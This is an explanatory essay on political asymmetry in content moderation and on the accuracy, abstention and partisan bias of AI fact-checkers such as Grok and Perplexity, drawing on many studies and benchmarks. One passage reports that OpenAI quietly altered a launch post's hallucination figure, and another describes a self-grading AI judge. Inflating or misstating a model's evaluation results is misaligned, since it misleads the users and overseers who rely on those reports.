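Platforms sanction supporters of the two main American parties unequally. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active during the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. JD Vance, then running for vice-president, attributed disparities of this kind to political bias. Reason, a libertarian magazine, questioned that inference in light of the study.

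To find out whether the groups had also behaved differently, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. These were the 20 most-shared sites in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Since critics might suspect the fact-checkers of leaning left, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites as well. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites in the month before the election. The difference held even when the researchers used only Republican laypeople's ratings, MIT Sloan reports.

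A neutral rule against sharing low-quality news could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, but Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis cannot rule out some bias by Twitter. People who post campaign hashtags also don't represent conservatives or liberals in general. The researchers did find similar associations in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, including data from 16 countries, so the pattern is not limited to one election. David Rand, one of the researchers, added that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

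Ratings of news sites are a crude measure of what people post, because an unreliable site can publish a true story and most posts contain no link. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, got closer to individual claims by studying Community Notes. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that called a post misleading, all written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Republicans wrote the posts flagged by 60% of the proposed notes. Among the 19,569 notes that reached Helpful status, the Republican share was 70%, which is 2.3 times the Democratic share.

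The most informative finding is that Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of proposed notes but 70% of those rated Helpful. If Democrats had dominated the programme, they could have proposed more notes on Republicans' posts, but bridging would have tended to hold back notes that only Democrats liked. Instead, 10.41% of notes on Republicans' posts became Helpful, against 6.78% of notes on Democrats' posts. Republicans' larger share was not simply due to posting more, because Democrats were the more active party in a random sample of 474,394 English posts. The share of Helpful notes that were on Republicans' posts was highest for health, at 81.9%, and lowest for the economy, at 63.7%.

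This is good evidence that left-leaning professionals don't create the whole difference, since professionals did not choose the notes. But 2.3 is less reliable as a measure of how much more misinformation Republicans post. The random sample covers posts of every kind since 2014, and a better comparison would use political posts from the same months with similar audiences. The estimate also drops to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers use only one of their two main methods for inferring party. And notes on Democrats' posts may have failed more often partly because they were worse. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in that period, of which 13 reached Helpful status, and many of the rest may have come from people who simply disliked him.

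AI fact-checkers show the same tilt. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Ownership and users' politics don't easily explain the result, because the two bots have different owners and the people who ask them for fact-checks lean in opposite political directions. But both bots may have been trained on much of the same text, and a bot answering in a public thread may have access to the author's identity. Records of ordinary use aren't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the posts themselves and how much from speaker bias.

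### If the standard itself leans

All of these comparisons depend on somebody's judgement of which sites are reliable or which posts are misleading. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that researchers often have no independent way to make that judgement. A trait found to predict belief in misinformation could therefore predict only belief in ideas the researchers dislike. They argue that relying on a consensus of scientists or fact-checkers does not solve the problem, because people who agree may share a bias.

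Suppose each of the two camps really posted 100 false claims, but the reference standard wrongly counts another 100 of Camp A's true claims as false, bringing its total to 200. A checker trained to match the standard flags 160 of those claims, 80 of which are actually true, plus 40 of Camp A's other true claims. It still flags 200 claims from Camp A and 125 from Camp B, and an audit using the same standard would still report identical error rates for the two camps. But the checker would be wrongly flagging 13.3% of Camp A's true claims and 5% of Camp B's. Someone with only the flag counts and the audit could not tell this checker from the fair one.

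Ratings from politically balanced crowds address part of this objection. If liberal fact-checkers had applied a standard unfair to conservatives, Republican laypeople should have rated the news sites differently enough to shrink the gap. They did not, so the gap is hard to attribute to raters being conservatives' political opponents.

Raters from both parties could still share a mistake. A layperson may distrust a small site only because it is unfamiliar, and if one party's activists link to more small sites, they will look worse even when their own party's raters judge the sites. Republicans who take surveys may also differ from those who post campaign hashtags. Community Notes avoids the problem of unfamiliar sites by judging individual posts, but its raters are volunteers, and people who usually disagree can still agree on something false. The crowd results make it less likely that a partisan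 standard explains the gap, but they do not show that the standard is correct. To show that, someone has to check particular claims against evidence that people in both parties can inspect, such as the police table in the crime example.

Uscinski and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim because its falsity would be apparent to everyone. People believe many things they have never looked up. The candidate's supporters could sincerely think that crime had doubled until they saw the police figures, and their earlier belief would not make the figures ambiguous. Uscinski and colleagues are more convincing when they recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, test a wider range of claims, and include expert positions that the researchers themselves might reject. If an audit tested an AI fact-checker only on claims popular on the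 right, it could not detect a tendency to excuse false claims popular on the left.

### Who chooses the claims

A fact-checker's choice of which claims to check can distort the record even when every verdict is correct. Suppose Camp A and Camp B each post 1,000 claims, of which 200 of Camp A's and 100 of Camp B's are false. If a perfect checker examines all of Camp A's claims but only a random half of Camp B's, it will flag 200 from Camp A and about 50 from Camp B. Camp A will then seem to post four times as many false claims as Camp B, when it actually posts twice as many. Readers can detect this distortion only by looking at the claims the checker didn't examine.

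Wack and Warren looked at 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok about. Of the posts Grok judged inaccurate, only 7.0% ever displayed a Community Note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Volunteers do focus on the less accurate posts, writing critical notes on 25.4% of those Grok judged inaccurate and 10.0% of those it judged accurate. Notes on the inaccurate posts were also more likely to be displayed. But 93% of the apparently inaccurate posts had no displayed note, so volunteers' choices strongly influence whose mistakes readers hear about.

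The same data show why errors are hard to count. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes displayed under posts Grok judged true dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details, and did not dispute the central claim. A note under such a post therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the volunteers or Grok made a mistake. If the candidate correctly posts that violent crime rose by 30%, volunteers might add a note that it had fallen by more than that in the previous decade. The party totals could change depending on whether an auditor counts such notes as wrongful flags on true claims.

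Volunteer contributors also choose different posts to check than other users do. On X, people can ask for a note to appear under a post, and *Request a Note* (2025) compares those requests with the notes contributors later wrote. The requests had little influence on contributors, and the political make-up of the posts that got notes was significantly different from that of the posts people had asked about. Contributors favoured posts that made definite claims and that a GPT model estimated to be more misleading, but they may also have favoured posts that were easier to assess. A preference for easier posts could have a political effect even though it has no political motive. For example, if one party's politicians use statistics and the other's speak in generalities, the first party will get more fact-checks.

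Users choose which claims Grok and Perplexity check. Since people in both parties ask more often about Republicans' posts, the bots would give Republicans more "false" verdicts even if both parties' posts were equally accurate. Comparing the share of each party's checked posts that the bots rate inaccurate corrects for the difference in volume, but it doesn't remove all of the selection bias, because people may ask about Republicans' posts for different reasons than they ask about Democrats'. A fact-checker could avoid this bias by checking a random sample of each party's claims, though many of those claims would be dull and few users would have asked about them. It could run the sample as an audit while still answering whatever people ask.

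### Facts, forecasts and values

Some critics think the problem starts before anyone counts errors, because much of what fact-checkers judge is not a matter of fact. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) object to several habits, including treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one, and rating predictions before the predicted events have happened. They argue that both habits come from a naive belief that facts are never ambiguous and never need interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this, they say, has no room for honest political disagreement about the facts and must treat a politician's differing account as a lie.

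Extending the crime example shows what worries them. Suppose the candidate posts, "Violent crime has doubled because our governor is soft on crime, and it will double again." A fact-checker can test "has doubled" against the police table. "Because" introduces a causal claim that the table alone cannot settle and that criminologists may disagree about. "Soft on crime" is an opinion, and "will double again" is a prediction. Rating the whole post "false" would be correct about the number, but some readers would take it as a ruling that the governor's policies are fine.

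Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the critics had condemned fact-checking as a whole on weak evidence. She said they had repeated the selection problem they complained of by drawing examples from several organisations that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, and had based some of their criticisms on anecdotes without figures. Amazeen presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that their work is important as long as politicians plainly deceive people.

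Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that shared political bias could explain this consistency as easily as shared access to the truth. That point is right, since two checkers trained on the leaning standard described above would agree perfectly and both be unfair to Camp A. But Amazeen's evidence of agreement does count against a different complaint, that fact-checkers' verdicts are arbitrary. Uscinski also insisted on distinguishing verifiable facts from claims about the future or about the causes of social and economic events.

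That distinction supports a narrower conclusion than Uscinski and Butler's. If forecasts and disputed causes are the problem, a fact-checker can decline to rule on them and still say whether the crime rate doubled. It would have to split compound statements, give a verdict on each part that evidence can settle, and say which parts it has not judged. This would make fact-checking less dramatic, and it would still require judgement, since someone has to decide which crimes and which years to count. *Fact-checking in journalism* argues for openly acknowledging such subjective elements, including in AI systems, which may otherwise reproduce the biases of the people whose work they copy.

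The boundary can be hard to draw. In a 2025 example, AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank, criticised the FactCheck.org headline "No Evidence for Trump's Claims of 'Rigged' or 'Phony' Job Numbers". It argued that no human or AI can search all existing information to prove that no evidence exists. Read literally, the headline claims more than a fact-checker could know. But most readers would probably take it to mean that Trump had offered no evidence and the fact-checkers had found none, which is a factual claim about a search. "Trump gave no evidence, and we found none in these sources" would have been harder to attack.

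This boundary matters more with LLMs because they have political leanings on questions of value. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to vote for or against real parliamentary motions: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The models voted most like centrist and left-wing parties and least like right-wing conservative ones. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Supporting a policy is also different from getting a fact wrong, and a model that favours higher taxes can still read a tax table correctly. But its leaning can decide the verdict when it judges whether a tax is "fair", because data alone can't settle that question.

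### The same claim under another name

Speaker bias is the easiest charge to test cleanly, because a researcher can change only the name on a claim. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested subjects, such as lockdowns and the status of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the statement had no named source, and in the others it was attributed to "a person", someone from a particular country, or an AI model.

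When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for all four models, although one came from Elon Musk's company and another from China. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in every model. The drop was largest in international politics, where agreement fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for o3-mini. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one defence of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

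It explained the second score by saying that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 similarly scored an argument for universal healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging statements against the view expected of such a speaker, rather than showing hostility to a nationality. If a fact-checker did this with American politicians, it would be hardest on those who broke with their own party. Simply comparing average verdicts for Republicans and Democrats might miss this bias entirely.

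These ratings measure agreement with statements that are often opinions, so they do not show that a true-or-false verdict would change as much. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested verdicts on claims that PolitiFact had rated. They gave each claim to a model as a social media post with a short profile of the poster, then changed only the poster's job. The poster might be a line cook or warehouse lead in one version and an accountant or company vice-president in another.

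In an October 2026 test, seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assessed 800 claims. None gave less credence to claims from posters with lower-status jobs. The only difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons favored these posters, whose claims Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 0.62 points less likely to be false on a scale from 0 to 100. The models did respond to other information in the profiles. When a profile mentioned that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false, the six models that used this scale rated the poster's claims between 1.3 and 7.0 points more likely to be false.

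AlDahoul and Zaki found that two openly available models, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, leaned more towards "false" when a poster had a lower-status job, though by less than one percentage point. Both were trained with versions of the published Tülu-3 recipe. Meta's own training of the model that Tülu-3 70B was built from did not create the effect. In OLMo-2, a lower-status job shifted answers slightly towards "true" before this training and slightly towards "false" after it, and the reversal appeared at the stage where the model learns from example conversations. The model could identify the job almost perfectly before and after, so training had changed how it used this information, not its ability to detect it. Finding no bias in one version of a fact-checker is therefore weak evidence about the next version if its developer has retrained it.

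Party labels matter most here, but the evidence on them is thinner. In a secondary analysis of 552 politically neutral claims, AlDahoul and Zaki varied whether the poster's profile said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing about party. For claims on which the model was close to undecided, training made Llama-3.1 70B more inclined to doubt Republican posters relative to Democratic ones by roughly 1 percentage point, and Tülu-3 70B by roughly 2.5. It moved OLMo-2 about 1 point in the opposite direction. In three model families, posts labelled Democratic also got fewer "false" verdicts than posts with no party label.

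These results give some evidence that party labels can affect verdicts, in a direction that depends on the model, but no basis for saying that today's commercial fact-checkers favour either party. The test of the seven commercial models varied jobs, not parties. The party figures measure how training changed each model rather than the total party gap in the finished product. A poster who gives a party label has also volunteered something personal, and models may react to that as well as to the party. The researchers also used neutral claims, because a party label can change what a political claim seems to mean, but political claims are the ones on which people fear bias.

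Doubting a poster who has often been wrong is reasonable when there is no better evidence, and Goldman likewise advises consulting track records. But if a checker examines one party's posts more often, that party's members will collect more "false" ratings even when both parties are equally accurate. A model given those ratings will then rate their next claims as less likely to be true, so unequal selection can create speaker bias without anyone intending it. When the police table is available, the verdict on a crime figure shouldn't depend on who posted it.

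Hiding the poster's name and profile would help only partly, because a post's wording can reveal the writer's party. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the text of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model named the correct party 64.4% of the time. Its internal activity contained much more information about party than its answers did, and a simple statistical test of that activity could rank a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam artificially strengthened this partisan signal, the model reversed its position on some policies and attributed invented quotations to real politicians. This shows that a model can respond to party without seeing a name, but not that the signal sways ordinary fact-checks.

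A developer could have one program restate each claim in plain words before another judges it. "Our weak governor has let violent crime double" would become a claim that the rate of reported violent crime has doubled. This removes most of the partisan wording, including the insult "weak", which no evidence could settle. But the restatement could also make a claim stricter or more generous, so an auditor would have to test both programs for bias.

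## How accurate AI fact-checks are, and by what standard

Researchers usually score an AI fact-checker by comparing its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, who often disagree with one another. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X agreed with the human ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, both significantly below the rate among humans.

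These agreement rates don't directly measure accuracy. Suppose every verdict is either true or false, and each human checker is right about 80% of posts, with independent errors. Two humans then agree on 68% of posts (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). An AI that never made a mistake would agree with each human on only 80%, and an AI that was right 60% of the time would agree on 56%. The weaker AI is 20 points less accurate than the humans, but its agreement rate is only 12 points lower. Real verdicts have more than two options, and people tend to make mistakes on the same hard posts, so Grok's accuracy can't be calculated from the 54.5% agreement rate.

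The figure also depends on which version of Grok the researchers tested. Agreement was higher for versions they reached through the programming interface (API), which lets developers send questions directly to a model. That rate did not differ significantly from the human rate, though a sample of 100 posts could easily be too small to show a modest difference. xAI may run a faster or cheaper setup in public threads, but the agreement rates aren't enough to confirm this.

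Another of their comparisons doesn't rely on a human standard. On posts that both bots rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one called a claim true and the other called it false. If they were testing the same version of the claim, at least one of them was wrong each time they contradicted each other. The less accurate bot must then have been wrong on at least 6.8% of all the posts both rated, and probably on more, since both can make the same mistake.

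Human checkers disagree partly because they differ on how strict to be. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims taken from chatbots' answers. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The specialists mostly accepted the same facts but set different thresholds for calling a claim accurate. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and reasonable people can differ on how many states must have said so for the claim to pass.

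### Six ratings and a borrowed answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using 6,137 claims from the archive of a single fact-checking organisation, PolitiFact, which ran from 2007 to October 2024. They gave each claim, with the name of whoever had made it, to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings ("true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and, for ridiculous falsehoods, "pants on fire") or answer "not enough information".

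The main score, called macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose PolitiFact rated 100 claims "mostly true", and a model gives that rating to 80 claims, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 50% (40 of 80) and its recall is 40% (40 of 100). F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.44. Macro F1 is the average of the six ratings' F1 scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one, and a model can't score well just by favouring the most common rating. A program that called every claim in the sample "false" would match PolitiFact 31% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did without web search, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08.

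| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did little better than comparable standard models when given the claim alone. Three of the four scored higher, by an average of 0.06, but the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower. Web search greatly improved the results of OpenAI's models but made Gemini's slightly worse. Gemini hardly ever cited a web page, so DeVerna and colleagues suspect it had trouble finding useful ones.

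For the last column, the researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the six that best matched the claim. Across all the models and settings, the summaries raised the score by an average of 233%. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the six included the summary of the article about the claim being checked. The models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their results support the first part better than the second, because copying a verdict about crime doesn't show that a model could reach one from the police table.

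With web search, GPT-4o could also find published fact-checks. It linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so its score of 0.76 partly measures how well it finds them. It would probably do worse on a claim that nobody had checked yet.

The six-way scale is harsh, however, because answering "false" where PolitiFact had chosen "pants on fire" counted as just as wrong as answering "true". Even GPT-4o with both web search and the summaries, which had the best score at 0.92, missed 36% of the "pants on fire" claims. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the ratings were reduced to true and false. On the full scale, it was right on between 10% and 47% of claims, depending on the rating. A model with a low score on the full scale can therefore still be fairly good at telling true from false. A high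 score on the two-way scale doesn't show that a model can recognise a half-truth.

### Newer models still reject true claims

The models DeVerna and colleagues tested all date from March 2025 or earlier. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) provides a partial update. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, to estimate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. The estimates had a macro F1 of 0.725 when converted into two-way verdicts. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims but only 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones.

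Some commercial models tested in October 2026 leaned further in the same direction. AlDahoul and Zaki measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on true and false claims, so random guessing scores 0.5. Seven models scored between 0.62 (GPT-5.4 mini) and 0.79 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The two weakest, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68–70% of true claims false. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or kept it low, so these are not the models' best possible results. But ChatGPT 3.5 had the same weakness on true claims in DeVerna and colleagues' 2023 headline experiment.

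How much this matters depends on how many of the claims people ask about are false. In the GPT-5.4 test, 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, so only about 4% of the model's "false" verdicts were wrong. If users instead asked about 50 true posts and 50 false ones, which is roughly the mix on X that Grok's own verdicts suggest, a model with the same error rates would call about 45 of the false posts false, but also about 17 of the true ones. More than a quarter of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

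This calculation probably underestimates accuracy on ordinary posts. PolitiFact tends to check true claims that sounded doubtful, and a post that correctly gives the date of an election should be easier to verify. Still, a model that is very reliable at identifying falsehoods can be much less reliable at confirming accurate posts.

### Tests built from known falsehoods

The same problem affects several public tests of chatbots. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked 11 chatbots in May 2026 about 10 provably false claims that were spreading online. This tests whether a chatbot repeats falsehoods but not whether it also rejects true claims, so a program that answered "false" to everything would pass. It also doesn't give an everyday error rate, because few people ask only about claims already proved false.

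Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, used questions closer to what a worried reader would ask. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article, so the models could not simply repeat Full Fact's verdict. In five months the organisation recorded 39 major errors, but it did not report how many questions it had asked, so the error rate is unknown.

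The list is more useful for showing where models fail. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern images or video. Most of the models said an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. Grok and ChatGPT both said a fire near Glasgow Central Station was in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. A checker can compare a written claim about crime with a table, but to identify a video, it has to find where the video first appeared or recognise something in it. Soon after an event, a web search may find little except other posts with the same false caption.

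When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its fact-checks, some answers improved, and all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now gave correct answers. Other answers did not improve. Grok's first answer had included a made-up quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Its later answer left out the quotation but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

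OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their models through the API, which differs from what most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also said that some questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files, which may have kept the model from seeing the material properly. These objections have some force, and two of the three Gemini models were from older generations. But the API does not always make a chatbot look worse, since Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the API than on X. Google said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them on Gemini's website, but by then Full Fact had contacted Google about the errors and published articles that Gemini could find.

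Grok had similar trouble with fake strikes and recycled war footage a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts. Grok's average accuracy is little help to a user trying to judge one alarming video.

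### Questions drawn from the news

Researchers can also base questions on published news, which avoids testing only falsehoods. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, Stanford HAI's audit used multiple-choice questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services. The questions covered details such as figures, places and named sources. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. So chatbots can answer questions about recent news accurately if a reliable outlet has already reported it.

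These scores are a generous estimate of fact-checking ability. When the researchers removed the answer options, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points. The questions also asked what the BBC had reported, whereas a fact-checker often has to decide which of two conflicting reports is right. Accuracy averaged 79.3% in Hindi, compared with at least 88.9% for the other five services. One Hindi question asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which BBC Hindi had reported as 7%. A model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, answered 10%, and was marked wrong. It had failed to find the BBC's article, but that doesn't establish which figure is correct.

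Most errors occurred because the model didn't find the right evidence. In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the model found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 32.7% it relied on a related source with different facts. When models found the right article, they almost always picked out the right detail. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so companies that respect its rules were at a disadvantage in this test.

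Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a mistake. The researchers altered one detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. In the crime example, a user might ask why the police chief had said that crime doubled, when the chief had said that it rose by 30%. People may ask questions like this when they want a chatbot to confirm something they half remember. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged fewer but answered more questions correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway.

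Wilde and colleagues, who work with the evaluation company Forum AI, used a broader set of 3,135 questions. Of these, 1,500 came from Reddit, social media and forums, 750 came from experts looking for likely failures, and 885 were synthetic prompts added to fill gaps and balance the political sides. The models could search the web. An AI judge broke each answer into claims and checked them.

| Model (May 2026) | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with at least one false claim |
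|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

The last two columns could give very different impressions of accuracy. Grok got fewer than 4 in 100 claims wrong, but more than 4 in 10 of its answers contained an error, because each answer made 19 claims. Neither number is quite what a reader of a fact-check needs, because the table counts a wrong date in the background the same as a wrong verdict, which matters more.

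The judge also sometimes rejected claims that experts accepted, and Wilde and colleagues estimate that roughly 85% of its "false" labels were correct or at least defensible. It ran on a combination of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the top-ranked model, GPT-5.5, was partly grading its own answers. A model may be more likely to accept claims that it would make itself. GPT-5.5's lead is large, and self-grading may not explain all of it, but a judge from another company would make the result more convincing.

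The same study found more worrying results on elections. Nearly 36% of the four chatbots' answers contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A factually correct answer could still fail because of a poor source or slanted wording, so the 90% figure is not an error rate.

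Questions from real voters gave a lower figure. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), in October 2026 the researchers asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote, and 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Registration rules differ by state and change between elections, so a model that relies on an old page can give an outdated answer.

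### Guessing when the answer is missing

An AI fact-checker should say when it lacks the evidence to judge a claim. Whether it does so is separate from how much it knows, and a high accuracy score can hide frequent guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can raise the score but can't lower it.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the habit separately, using a set of difficult questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions test factual recall in business, law, health, software, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

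Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 24 wrong, a rate of 60%. A second model answers 40 correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 57, for a rate of 3 out of 60, or 5%. The first model answers more questions correctly but gives eight times as many wrong answers. On the company's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, they almost tie, at 36 and 37. The first model might be reasonable as a search assistant, but the second is safer as a fact-checker if wrong verdicts persuade people. Readers can also misread an inconclusive verdict, however.

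In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Only one model answered more questions correctly than Astra, so lack of knowledge does not explain Astra's high rate. The test measured recall, not the checking of political claims with web search, and the 59% is not the share of all questions that Astra got wrong. The results do suggest that when a search finds nothing useful, Astra is much more likely than Argon to answer anyway.

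Other tests use the word "hallucination" for other faults, so a hallucination rate means little unless the developer also says what the model had to do. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when summarising a document they are given. Rates for the newest models from four leading developers ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, worse than the 7.0% of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model that rarely guesses from memory can still add claims that aren't in its source. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, from 4.2% to 2% within hours.

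DeVerna and colleagues tested models on political claims and found that most chose "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of them. The models often gave a verdict when the right summary was missing and abstained when it was there. But the search almost always found the right article, so the test included few claims on which the models should have abstained, and breaking news would include many more such claims.

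### Accuracy and political fairness

None of these accuracy scores can show whether a checker treats the parties equally. A checker that judges 100 claims from each party is 90% accurate whether it makes 10 mistakes on each side or 20 on one side and none on the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report errors by party, and separately for true and false claims, because many models are much worse at recognising true ones.

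Detecting whether a bot is less accurate on one party's posts takes far more data than most tests collect. If a sample of 100 posts contained 50 from each party, and a bot matched human checkers on about 55% of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 points between the parties. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 760 posts from each party. A test with ten false claims is far too small. Even a large sample would not reveal a bias in the reference standard, such as PolitiFact's verdicts.

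An AI model can also make few factual errors and still give slanted answers. In the study by Wilde and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made the fewest factual errors, but 25.2% of its answers failed a neutrality test that checked for problems such as one-sided framing and accepting a loaded premise. Among its failures with a clear direction, those leaning left outnumbered those leaning right by 15.5 to 1. The ratio was 12.7 to 1 for Claude and 4.9 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok's failures leaned right by 4.2 to 1. These figures come from AI judges applying rules that the researchers call debatable, and they describe whole answers to political questions, not true-or-false verdicts. They are still a good reason not to treat a low error rate as proof of neutrality.

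Researchers could look for slant without relying on human fact-checkers by taking the posts on which Grok and Perplexity contradict each other and counting which party each bot's verdict helped. If Grok's verdicts usually helped Republicans and Perplexity's usually helped Democrats, at least one bot would be making mistakes that favoured a side, though the count could not show which. An even split would be less informative, because two bots with the same bias would seldom contradict each other on the posts where that bias affected their verdicts.

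## Tracing claims to their sources

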